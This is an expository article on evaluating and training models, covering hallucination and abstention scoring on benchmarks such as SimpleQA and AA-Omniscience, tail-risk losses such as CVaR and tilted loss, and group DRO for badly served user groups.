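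The definition of "error" also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines truth only by the training distribution. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theorem instead lets the researcher decide which texts count as valid.

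*The System Hallucination Scale* lists another cause in post-training, where people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A model trained on these ratings could state falsehoods confidently even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues explain the second stage by arguing that tests reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors but 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so a made-up answer can still outscore an honest "I don't know".

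In 2026 they tested how such grading affects a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows the effect per 100 SimpleQA questions, calculated from their rounded scores.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 |

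Accuracy fell for all four models, but their scores rose under a scoring rule that subtracts 1 point per error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a remedy that most users would want.

This supports the claim that accuracy discourages such remedies, but the experiment can't show how much of today's guessing results from developers' choices. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

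### Stating the penalty in the question

How much a wrong answer harms a user depends on the situation. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each benchmark question state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and the score would not reflect a single attitude to risk.

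With such instructions added to SimpleQA, the four models in the table abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the double-checking step, all four had negative scores at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

They also report that double-checking improved every score once the prompt stated the rule, even when errors carried no penalty. Without a penalty the model had no reason to abstain, so in that case a different procedure was used, in which the model chose the better of its two answers.

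Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how often a model abstains more than the threshold does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A high abstention rate therefore does not show that a model is following the threshold.

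Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their decisions still barely responded to the threshold. Two of the larger models he tried, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond in this test, but they hardly changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to wording. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 other prompts the researchers tried, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

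### Training a model to follow the threshold

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found a simple reason why earlier attempts to train one model to follow many thresholds failed. In this kind of training, the model produces a group of responses to each question, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The common algorithm GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

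Suppose half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong. With a threshold of 50% the scores are 1 and −1, and with a threshold of 90% they are 1 and −9. GRPO normalizes both pairs to 1 and −1, so the larger penalty is lost. The penalty's size affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. This left very large penalties at high thresholds, which could dominate training, so they gradually scaled the scores by a factor that shrinks as the threshold rises. By the end, a right answer scored 1 − t and a wrong one scored −t. Multiplying every score for a question by the same positive number does not change when answering is better than saying "I don't know".

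They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. This is a clear improvement over the earlier method, which hardly responded to the threshold. But a user who asked for 90% accuracy would still have received less accurate answers on average. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a scoring rule rewards a model for answering selectively but does not ensure that it accurately estimates its chance of being right.

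Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a calibrated probability and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%, as it should. The method needs labelled examples that resemble the questions users will ask. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects, it scored worse at a threshold of 75% than declining every question would have.

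### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The best-known current test of this behaviour is AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched it because grading without a penalty encourages models to attempt every question. The current version has 3,000 questions. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / all responses that are not correct,

where the denominator includes refusals. For Model X the rate is 60/60, or 100%, and for Model Y it is 2/62, or 3%. The test also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is −20 for X and 36 for Y.

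Artificial Analysis published the following rates in October and November 2026. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses to reason before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The settings differ between companies, so the table compares models as Artificial Analysis ran them, not at equal effort.

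A hallucination rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis lists net scores of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon at these settings. These scores and the hallucination rates imply that Opus got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus and Carbon are current examples of X and Y. Opus is more accurate, but Carbon is better for anyone who would deduct more than about half a point for a wrong answer.

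The hallucination rate is an odd target. If Opus replaced one "I don't know" with a right answer, its rate would go up slightly, because the number of wrong answers would stay the same and the denominator would shrink. A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B.

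These problems are smaller when accuracy counts too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. But the effective penalty for a wrong answer still varies by model. At these weights, another answer from Opus would improve its expected total only if the chance of being right was above about 84%. For Carbon, the threshold would be about 58%.

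Comparisons over time also need care. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions in October, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that the newer model guesses more. Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. The 51% is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra, which the company first announced as 4.2% and changed to 2% within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

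### The cost of refusing too often

A model also serves users poorly when it declines questions it would probably have answered correctly. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, declining a question with a 90% chance of success gives up an expected 0.8 points. In Moon's results, one model, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. It had answered about 155 of those 483 (32%) correctly when told always to answer.

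No real method could recover all of those answers without errors, but a better one could recover some. On average across the 12 models, the prompt that named "I abstain" got about 11% of the gain that perfect selection would have given at this threshold. Moon's external threshold got about 39% when he calibrated it on questions from the same datasets.

The scoring rule itself can also make refusals look too cheap. It gives "I don't know" a score of 0, as if the user lost nothing by having to look elsewhere. If a refusal costs r points, answering pays when

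q > (L − r)/(1 + L).

With a 3-point penalty for errors, a half-point penalty r for refusing lowers the threshold from 75% to 62.5%. The refusal penalty is small for someone who can check a date in seconds and large for someone with no other source. Errors can also do little harm. Artificial Analysis notes that an attempt that might not work can still be useful in programming, where the user can often run the code to find out.

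A model that is unsure of the exact answer can sometimes give a less specific one. Asked for a birthday, it might be unsure of the day but fairly sure of the season, and "sometime in autumn" could be all the user needs. A test that accepts only the exact date would mark that reply wrong, even if it also gave credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude, but consider it an improvement on right and wrong alone.

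## Rare examples: minimising the largest losses instead of the average

A penalty for wrong answers changes the loss on each question. Developers can instead keep the per-example loss and replace the average with a summary that gives more weight to the largest losses. Model A was confident but wrong about one of the ten henhouse pictures, yet it had a lower mean cross-entropy than Model B, which was hesitant but always correct. Model A ranks below Model B on any score that depends mainly on the largest losses.

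### Four ways to combine the losses

Let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the losses on n examples. The maximum loss is simply the largest of them:

max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ).

The average top-k loss, which Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, introduced as a training objective, is

(1/k) × (sum of the k largest losses).

It equals the maximum when k = 1 and the mean when k = n.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction τ of the examples. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which is the smallest value that

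η + (1/(τn)) × [max(ℓ₁ − η, 0) + … + max(ℓₙ − η, 0)]

can take for any number η. The number η works as a threshold, and only losses above it count. When τn is a whole number k, CVaR is the same as the average top-k loss. The formula is useful because an algorithm can adjust η along with the model's parameters and never has to sort the losses.

The exponentially tilted loss, which Li (2021), in *Tilted empirical risk minimization*, explains for general readers, is

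(1/t) × ln[(e^(tℓ₁) + … + e^(tℓₙ))/n].

It approaches the mean as t approaches 0 and the maximum as t grows.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Average of the worst fifth (k = 2 or τ = 0.2) | 2.31 | 0.51 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 2.39 | 0.51 |
| Maximum | 4.61 | 0.51 |

B's losses are all equal, so its score is the same under the mean, CVaR and the tilted loss. A small departure from the mean reverses the ranking. CVaR ranks B first for any fraction below about 92%, and the tilted loss does so for any t above about 0.04.

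With cross-entropy and a tilt of 1, the tilted loss is minus the logarithm of the harmonic mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct labels. Mean cross-entropy uses the geometric mean instead. The harmonic mean is 0.09 for A and 0.60 for B. During training, the tilt weights each example in proportion to e^(tℓ). At t = 1, A's error would have 92% of the total weight in the next training step, compared with 10% under the mean loss.

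The choice of per-example loss still matters. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that with the 0/1 loss, CVaR is the error rate divided by τ, capped at 1. CVaR therefore never ranks a classifier with more errors above one with fewer, so it adds no information beyond accuracy for a user who counts only right answers.

### Typical and rare examples

*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) argues that the maximum loss can matter even to users who count only right answers. If the maximum 0/1 loss is below 1, every loss must be 0, so the classifier makes no training errors. An average below 1 shows only that the classifier got at least one example right. To rule out errors on m examples, the average would have to be below 1/m.

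Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that the last few training errors can be worth removing because they may all be of one kind. Developers often see little point in removing them, because chance differences between the training data and future inputs matter more. In Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's example, a face detector learns from typical pictures to look for an ellipse, eyes, a nose and a mouth, but learns little about how to handle a watermelon that seems to have eyes. If one training picture in 1,000 is of this rare kind, a detector with an error rate of 0.1% could be wrong about all of them. Pictures that are rare in training may also be common for some users, for example because they live on a different continent from the people who collected the data.

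A few rare examples can be enough to correct the model. Suppose the only rules that fit the typical pictures require some combination of eyes, nose, mouth and skin colour. The right rule requires all four, and each rare picture lacks exactly one. If each feature is missing from at least an eighth of the rare pictures, the chance that none of 45 rare pictures lacks a nose is at most (7/8)^45, or 0.25%. The same bound holds for the other three features, so 45 rare pictures expose every wrong rule with a probability of at least 99%. But they help only if the training algorithm makes the model classify them correctly, and misclassifying all 45 in a set of 45,000 pictures adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

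To get these pictures right, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler propose an algorithm called Focused Online Learning, which works on top of an ordinary training method:

1. Give each of the m training examples a weight of 1.
2. Draw one example. Half the time, draw it uniformly at random. Otherwise, draw it with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Record the model's loss ℓ on this example, then take one ordinary training step on it.
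4. Multiply the example's weight by e^(ηℓ/p), where p is the overall probability of drawing it in step 2 and η is a small constant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then combine several versions of the model from random points in training by majority vote.

With the recommended η of 1/(2m) and the 0/1 loss, an error on the first draw raises that example's weight by 65%, while a right answer leaves it unchanged. Dividing by p corrects for the algorithm drawing some examples more often than others. The uniform draws keep every example in use, so the algorithm can detect when the model starts to get an old one wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that after enough rounds the majority vote very probably makes no training errors, as long as the underlying method makes a limited number of mistakes in total.

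The algorithm was tested on about 274,000 small images, of which 28,000 showed faces. It reached zero training errors after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training still had an error rate of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. On test images, the error rate was 0.14% for the algorithm and 0.35% for ordinary training.

Before the comparison, however, the researchers removed every image that an ordinary network got wrong. This ensured that a network could fit the remaining data, but it probably also removed many of the wrong labels that could have misled the algorithm. The test error is also an average, so it does not show how many of the avoided errors were on rare pictures.

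### An opponent who reweights the examples

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) describes these objectives as a game. The developer chooses a model. An imaginary opponent then divides a total weight of 1 among the examples to make the weighted average

q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ

as large as possible. The developer looks for the model with the lowest result.

The objective depends on what the opponent may do. An unrestricted opponent puts all the weight on the worst example, which gives the maximum loss. Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Inside the Ball*, call this an extreme case of DRO. If no example may have more than 1/τ times its usual weight, the objective is CVaR. With ten pictures and τ = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 per picture, so the opponent puts half the weight on the picture A gets wrong and half on another, which gives a CVaR of 2.31.

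The tilted loss lets the opponent choose any weights but subtracts a penalty for unequal ones. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen weights from equal weights, divided by t. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With t = 1, the opponent puts 92% of the weight on A's error. This raises the weighted loss to 4.22, and subtracting the penalty of 1.83 leaves 2.39.

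The weights represent ways the mix of inputs could change after training. A's CVaR of 2.31 is its average loss in the worst mix where none of the ten pictures has become more than five times as common. The calculation does not cover new kinds of pictures, and it may guard against changes that will never happen, since the pictures with the highest losses may have nothing else in common. Some versions of DRO therefore let the opponent reweight only groups defined in advance.

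### If the tenth label is wrong

The case for B depends on the tenth label being correct. Suppose the tenth picture is labelled "fox" but shows a cat. Model A gave "fox" a probability of 0.01, so it was right, while Model B gave it 0.60 and was wrong. A now has ten right answers to B's nine, and the owner of the hens should prefer A. The scores don't change, because they are calculated from the recorded label. The mean still ranks A first, but the maximum, the worst fifth and the tilted loss all rank B first, even though A is now the better model.

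Training on the largest losses can also make a model's answers worse when some labels are wrong. If one of ten nearly identical pictures without a fox is wrongly labelled "fox", and the model has to give all ten the same fox probability, the mean cross-entropy is lowest at 0.1 and the maximum loss is lowest at 0.5. The maximum loss would still be lowest at 0.5 if only one label in a million were wrong.

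CVaR is less sensitive. In this example it is lowest when the model gives a fox a probability of 0.1/τ, up to a limit of 0.5. That probability is 0.2 for the worst half of the examples and 0.5 for the worst fifth. The model therefore keeps answering "no fox" only if the tail fraction τ is more than twice the share of wrong labels. Fan and colleagues prove a similar result for the hinge loss. With unlimited data, minimising the average top-k loss gives the best possible answers if k/n is more than twice the best possible classifier's error rate.

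The same thing happens when the labels are right but the outcome is uncertain. If every patient in a dataset had a 10% risk of pneumonia, the model with the lowest CVaR over the worst half would predict 20%. Users who need accurate probabilities would have to correct such a model after training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge that when training minimises the maximum loss, a single outlier can make the result meaningless, and they suggest two standard remedies. One is to train on a random sample small enough to contain no outliers but large enough to include some rare examples. In their illustration, this requires about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier, a ratio few real datasets will reach. The other is to let the algorithm ignore up to a fixed number of examples. But wrong labels and unusual pictures can both cause a high loss, so the algorithm may ignore the rare examples it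 is supposed to learn.

Some researchers instead reduce the influence of examples with high losses. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) chooses weights that make the average loss small, because examples with high losses are more likely to have wrong labels. A negative tilt also reduces their influence. At t = −1, the tilted loss is minus the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which is 0.11 for A and 0.51 for B. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach, which it calls optimistic, for errors in the training data, and the pessimistic approach, which gives high losses more weight, for changes after training.

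A developer who knows where the labels came from can sometimes tell unusual examples from mislabelled ones. Li describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated labellers, 20 always right and 80 choosing labels at random. Applying a negative tilt to each labeller's combined loss worked about as well as a method that was given the list of reliable labellers in advance. Random labelling produces high losses on many of a labeller's images, whereas one unusual image barely affects the labeller's total.

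### Average top-k in linear models

The average top-k loss, which is the mean of the k largest losses, was an early compromise between the mean and the maximum. Fan and colleagues argued that minimising the mean over all examples can leave a model wrong on a small cluster of unusual examples in order to reduce the loss on many that it already gets right. The top-k loss leaves out examples once their losses are low enough. On artificial data with 200 points and some outliers, a linear classifier trained with k = 10 came closer to the best possible classifier than those trained on the mean or the maximum.

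They also trained linear classifiers on eight small real datasets and chose k using separate validation data. The table shows the average share of test examples misclassified over ten random splits for five of these datasets. These results are for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

| Dataset | Maximum loss | Average loss | Average top-k loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 22.41% | 20.46% | 16.76% |
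| Australian | 19.88% | 14.27% | 11.70% |
| German | 28.24% | 25.36% | 23.28% |
| Titanic | 26.50% | 22.77% | 22.44% |
| Spambase | 21.30% | 8.36% | 8.36% |

Minimising the maximum loss gave the most errors on all eight datasets, as one would expect if they contain outliers or uncertain outcomes. The top-k loss gave fewer errors than the mean on seven and tied on Spambase. This comparison favoured the top-k loss because the search over k included k = n, which is the mean. The results show that users would have received more right answers with the top-k loss, but not whether the worst losses on new data were lower.

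### Training deep networks on the largest losses

The largest losses are harder to minimise in a large network than in a small linear model. An algorithm minimising the mean loss can use the slope on one randomly chosen example as an unbiased estimate of the slope on the whole dataset, but to minimise the maximum it first has to find the worst example. Carmon and colleagues prove that even for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, the number of passes through the data needed to get within ε of the lowest possible maximum grows at least as fast as ε^(−2/3) in the worst case. Making ε 1,000 times smaller can therefore require 100 times as many passes.

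Training on the maximum loss is also unstable, because a single case determines each step. *The Simulacrum* (2026), which trains forecasting networks on simulated data, replaces the maximum with a smoother formula that differs from the tilted loss only by a constant.

If τ is 0.05, about 95% of randomly drawn examples have losses below the CVaR threshold and contribute nothing to the training step. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) reduces this waste by learning to draw high-loss examples more often. But *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) points out that storing a loss estimate for every example is impractical for language-model datasets with billions of them. It adds that a high loss early in training is only weak evidence that an example is hard.

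A method that takes less computation is to process a small batch of examples and train only on those with the highest losses. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this with several networks, each of which uses a different share of every batch, from half to all of it. They don't use smaller shares because training on only 38 examples from a batch of 128 can be unstable. Using disagreement between the networks to identify unfamiliar inputs and to choose which medical images to leave to a person worked better than earlier methods of this kind. These results do not show that the largest losses on new data became smaller.

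A large network may also have no training errors left to remove. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly but only 93% of the test images, and its mean training loss rounded to 0.00. Its maximum 0/1 loss on the training data was already 0, so minimising that maximum could not have improved the network.

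*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. For linear models with more parameters than needed to fit the training data, and for very wide networks, it shows that a large class of methods that reweight training examples, including DRO, does no better than minimising the average loss. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

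### Whether the gains carry over to new data

Lower losses on the worst training examples do not reliably lead to lower losses on the worst new ones. Ramirez and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence, although their method limits the loss on each training example rather than directly minimising the maximum loss or CVaR. They trained networks to estimate a person's age from a photograph. The losses in the table are squared errors, with ages rescaled to have a variance of 1. The second and third rows show two versions of the method that allow exceptions to the limit but penalise them.

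| Training method | Largest training loss | Largest test loss | Mean test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 11.11 | 0.42 |
| Limit on each loss, first setting | 0.30 | 11.42 | 0.38 |
| Limit on each loss, second setting | 2.58 | 10.78 | 0.37 |

The network with the smallest maximum loss on the training photographs had a larger maximum on the test photographs than the ordinary network, and the smallest test maximum came from the network with by far the largest training maximum. Each test maximum depends on a single photograph, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, these results don't support using the training maximum to predict the worst errors users will see.

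The results were better when Ramirez and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. On validation data, the new method gave a lower CVaR than ordinary training across the range of tail fractions. Ordinary training left more pairs with a very low loss but also more with a very high one. This is the trade-off the method should produce, and here it carried over to new examples.

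Other work on language models applies the idea to rewards, where higher is better. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gradually concentrated training on the prompts that led to the worst scores. With GPT-2 and GPT-J, this produced fewer bad replies to toxic prompts, and the models also did better over all prompts than models trained on the average reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) found that following the slope of CVaR usually worked better than discarding all but the worst examples. It also describes a single model that takes the desired tail fraction as an input and nearly matches separate models for each fraction.

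Hard examples can also be a good use of a limited labelling budget. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), three language models trained with GRPO on the hardest problems soon overtook those trained on other selections. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that in linear models with abundant data, keeping the right hard examples can make the error shrink in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P, where P is the amount of data. A hundred times as much data then reduces the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The proof does not cover neural networks. The paper also finds that easy examples are better when models learn from the output of earlier models.

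Hard examples help with new inputs only if the model learns a pattern from them. A network can also reduce its loss on an unusual picture by memorising it, which doesn't help with other unusual pictures. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that networks mainly memorise hard examples in adversarial training, where developers train a network on images with small changes designed to cause errors.

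Developers therefore need to measure the largest losses on data they did not train on, which takes more examples than measuring the mean. With 1,000 validation examples, the average over the worst 5% depends on only 50 of them. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the cutoff for the largest losses must also be estimated from the same data. Theoretical limits on the difference between training and validation CVaR are a poor substitute for this measurement. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) measured that difference after adding random noise to the parameters of ordinary trained models. More noise lowered the theoretical limit, but in many settings the actual difference increased.

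A new objective for classifiers should also have to beat temperature scaling. Rescaling Model A to a confidence of 0.9 lowers its maximum loss from 4.61 to 2.30, and a network trained on its largest losses could show a similar improvement just by being less confident. When Hanselle and colleagues tried several robust training methods on images and on models of human preferences, the best method depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data. Combining methods often worked better than the best single one.

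## Groups of people served badly by a model with a good average

Rare errors are a more serious problem when they keep affecting the same people. Suppose 95% of the users of a speech recogniser are native speakers and 5% are not, and a developer has to choose between two models:

| | Loss for native speakers | Loss for non-native speakers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1.50 = 0.170 |
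| Model G | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.1725 |

The developer chooses F because its average loss is lower by 0.0025. For non-native speakers, F gives the correct words a geometric mean probability of only 0.22 (e^(−1.5)), while G gives them 0.55. For native speakers, the probabilities are 0.90 with F and 0.86 with G, a difference they would hardly notice. G would have the lower average if non-native speakers made up more than 5.3% of the data.

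### Users who leave

A badly served group can also shrink. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that people give up on a product that often fails them, and then provide no data for its next version. In their model, the number of users from a group in the next round is

current users × ν(the group's average loss) + new users,

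where ν is the share of users who stay. This share falls as the loss rises, and in some examples they set it to e^(−loss).

Suppose F starts with 9,500 native and 500 non-native speakers, and 950 new native and 50 new non-native speakers join each round. After one round, F has kept 90% of the native speakers but only 22% of the non-native speakers, so the non-native share of all users drops from 5% to 1.7%. If the developer now compares the same two models on the new data, F's lead grows from 0.0025 to 0.034.

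This can happen even if the groups start out equal. Suppose half the users want the number 1 and half want −1. The model has to give everyone the same number, and the loss is the squared error. The best output is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If chance raises the first group's share to 51%, the best output becomes 0.02. The first group's loss falls to 0.96 and the second group's rises to 1.04, so more of the second group leaves. In the next round the first group's share is 51.1%, and the gap keeps growing.

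Hashimoto and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group. The developer only chooses α, the share of the smallest group to protect, and then minimises

η + C × √(average of max(ℓ − η, 0)²), where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1),

using whichever number η makes the result smallest. As with CVaR, only losses above η count, but squaring gives the largest ones extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no group with a share of at least α can have an average loss above this value. If everyone in a group has the same loss and α is 0.05, the value is exactly the worst group's loss, 1.50 for F and 0.60 for G, so G ranks first. If losses vary a lot within groups, the value can be far above every group's average, and training may concentrate on a few bad cases in a group that the model generally serves well.

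In a simulation with two groups of equal size, the model from ordinary training was about equally accurate for both at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With the new objective, it stayed at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the objective on people, using systems that suggest the next word of a tweet. They trained ten systems on 366,361 tweets with different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of users leaving and developers retraining. With the new objective, the minority group's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who stayed rose from 70% to 85%, while the majority group did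 slightly worse.

Since the rounds were simulated, the experiment doesn't show that real users would leave in this pattern. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, which the training loss doesn't take into account. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

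### When the developer knows the groups

A developer who has a group label for every training example can protect the groups directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest one, a method called group DRO. The imaginary opponent who reweights examples can now reweight only whole groups. Each training step has three parts:

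1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take an ordinary training step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose both groups of speakers start with a weight of 0.5 and η is 0.1. After one example from a non-native speaker with a loss of 1.50, that group's weight rises to 0.54. If the losses did not change, it would reach 0.94 after 20 examples from each group. In practice, the larger training steps lower this group's loss, so its weight grows more slowly. The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the training time.

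Sagawa and colleagues formed a group from each combination of a label and another attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

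Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. The table compares ordinary training (ERM) with group DRO and with training that uses fixed weights to make all groups count equally.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
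| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

The gain for the worst group is large, but the group is small. Blond men make up about 0.9% of the CelebA training images. If they are the worst group, group DRO makes three or four fewer errors on them per 1,000 typical photographs and about 23 more on everyone else. It would do less total harm only if an error on a blond man did nearly seven times as much harm as an error on anyone else. The case for group DRO is much stronger if the errors would otherwise always fall on the same people, or if future users include more of them.

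Fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO. Suppose one model has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, a second has losses of 1 and 0, and a third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss, but its weighted average is always 0.6, while at least one of the other two has a weighted average of 0.5 or less. Minimizing the weighted average would therefore never select the third model. Fixed weights also did badly on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often signal a contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with fixed weights and 77.7% with group DRO.

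### Why weights stop mattering

Reweighting does little for a large network that already fits all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights affect such a network early in training but matter less as training continues.

The weights still change the size of the training steps. But when an answer is right and the scores of two labels differ by a large m, the loss is about e^(−m). A weight of 19 changes this to e^(−(m − 2.94)), because ln 19 is 2.94, so the weighted example needs a difference about 3 larger to reach the same loss. That is a lot if the other examples have a difference of 5, but very little once training has raised it to 50. In a linear model, the boundary between the classes ends up almost where it would have been without weights.

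*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that researchers had shown this failure only for losses with such an exponential tail. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) adds that even linear models approach the final boundary extremely slowly, so the weights can still have an effect if the developer stops training early.

Group DRO has the same problem once every group's training loss is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues compared full training with two ways of preventing a perfect fit. One multiplies the usual penalty on large parameters by 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, and the other stops training early. The table shows test accuracy.

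| Dataset | Training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Full | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Full | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
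| CelebA | Stopped early | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

After full training, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly. Group DRO still raised test accuracy on the worst group by 17 points on Waterbirds, but it made no difference on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues' statement that it brought no improvement in this setting is therefore true only of CelebA.

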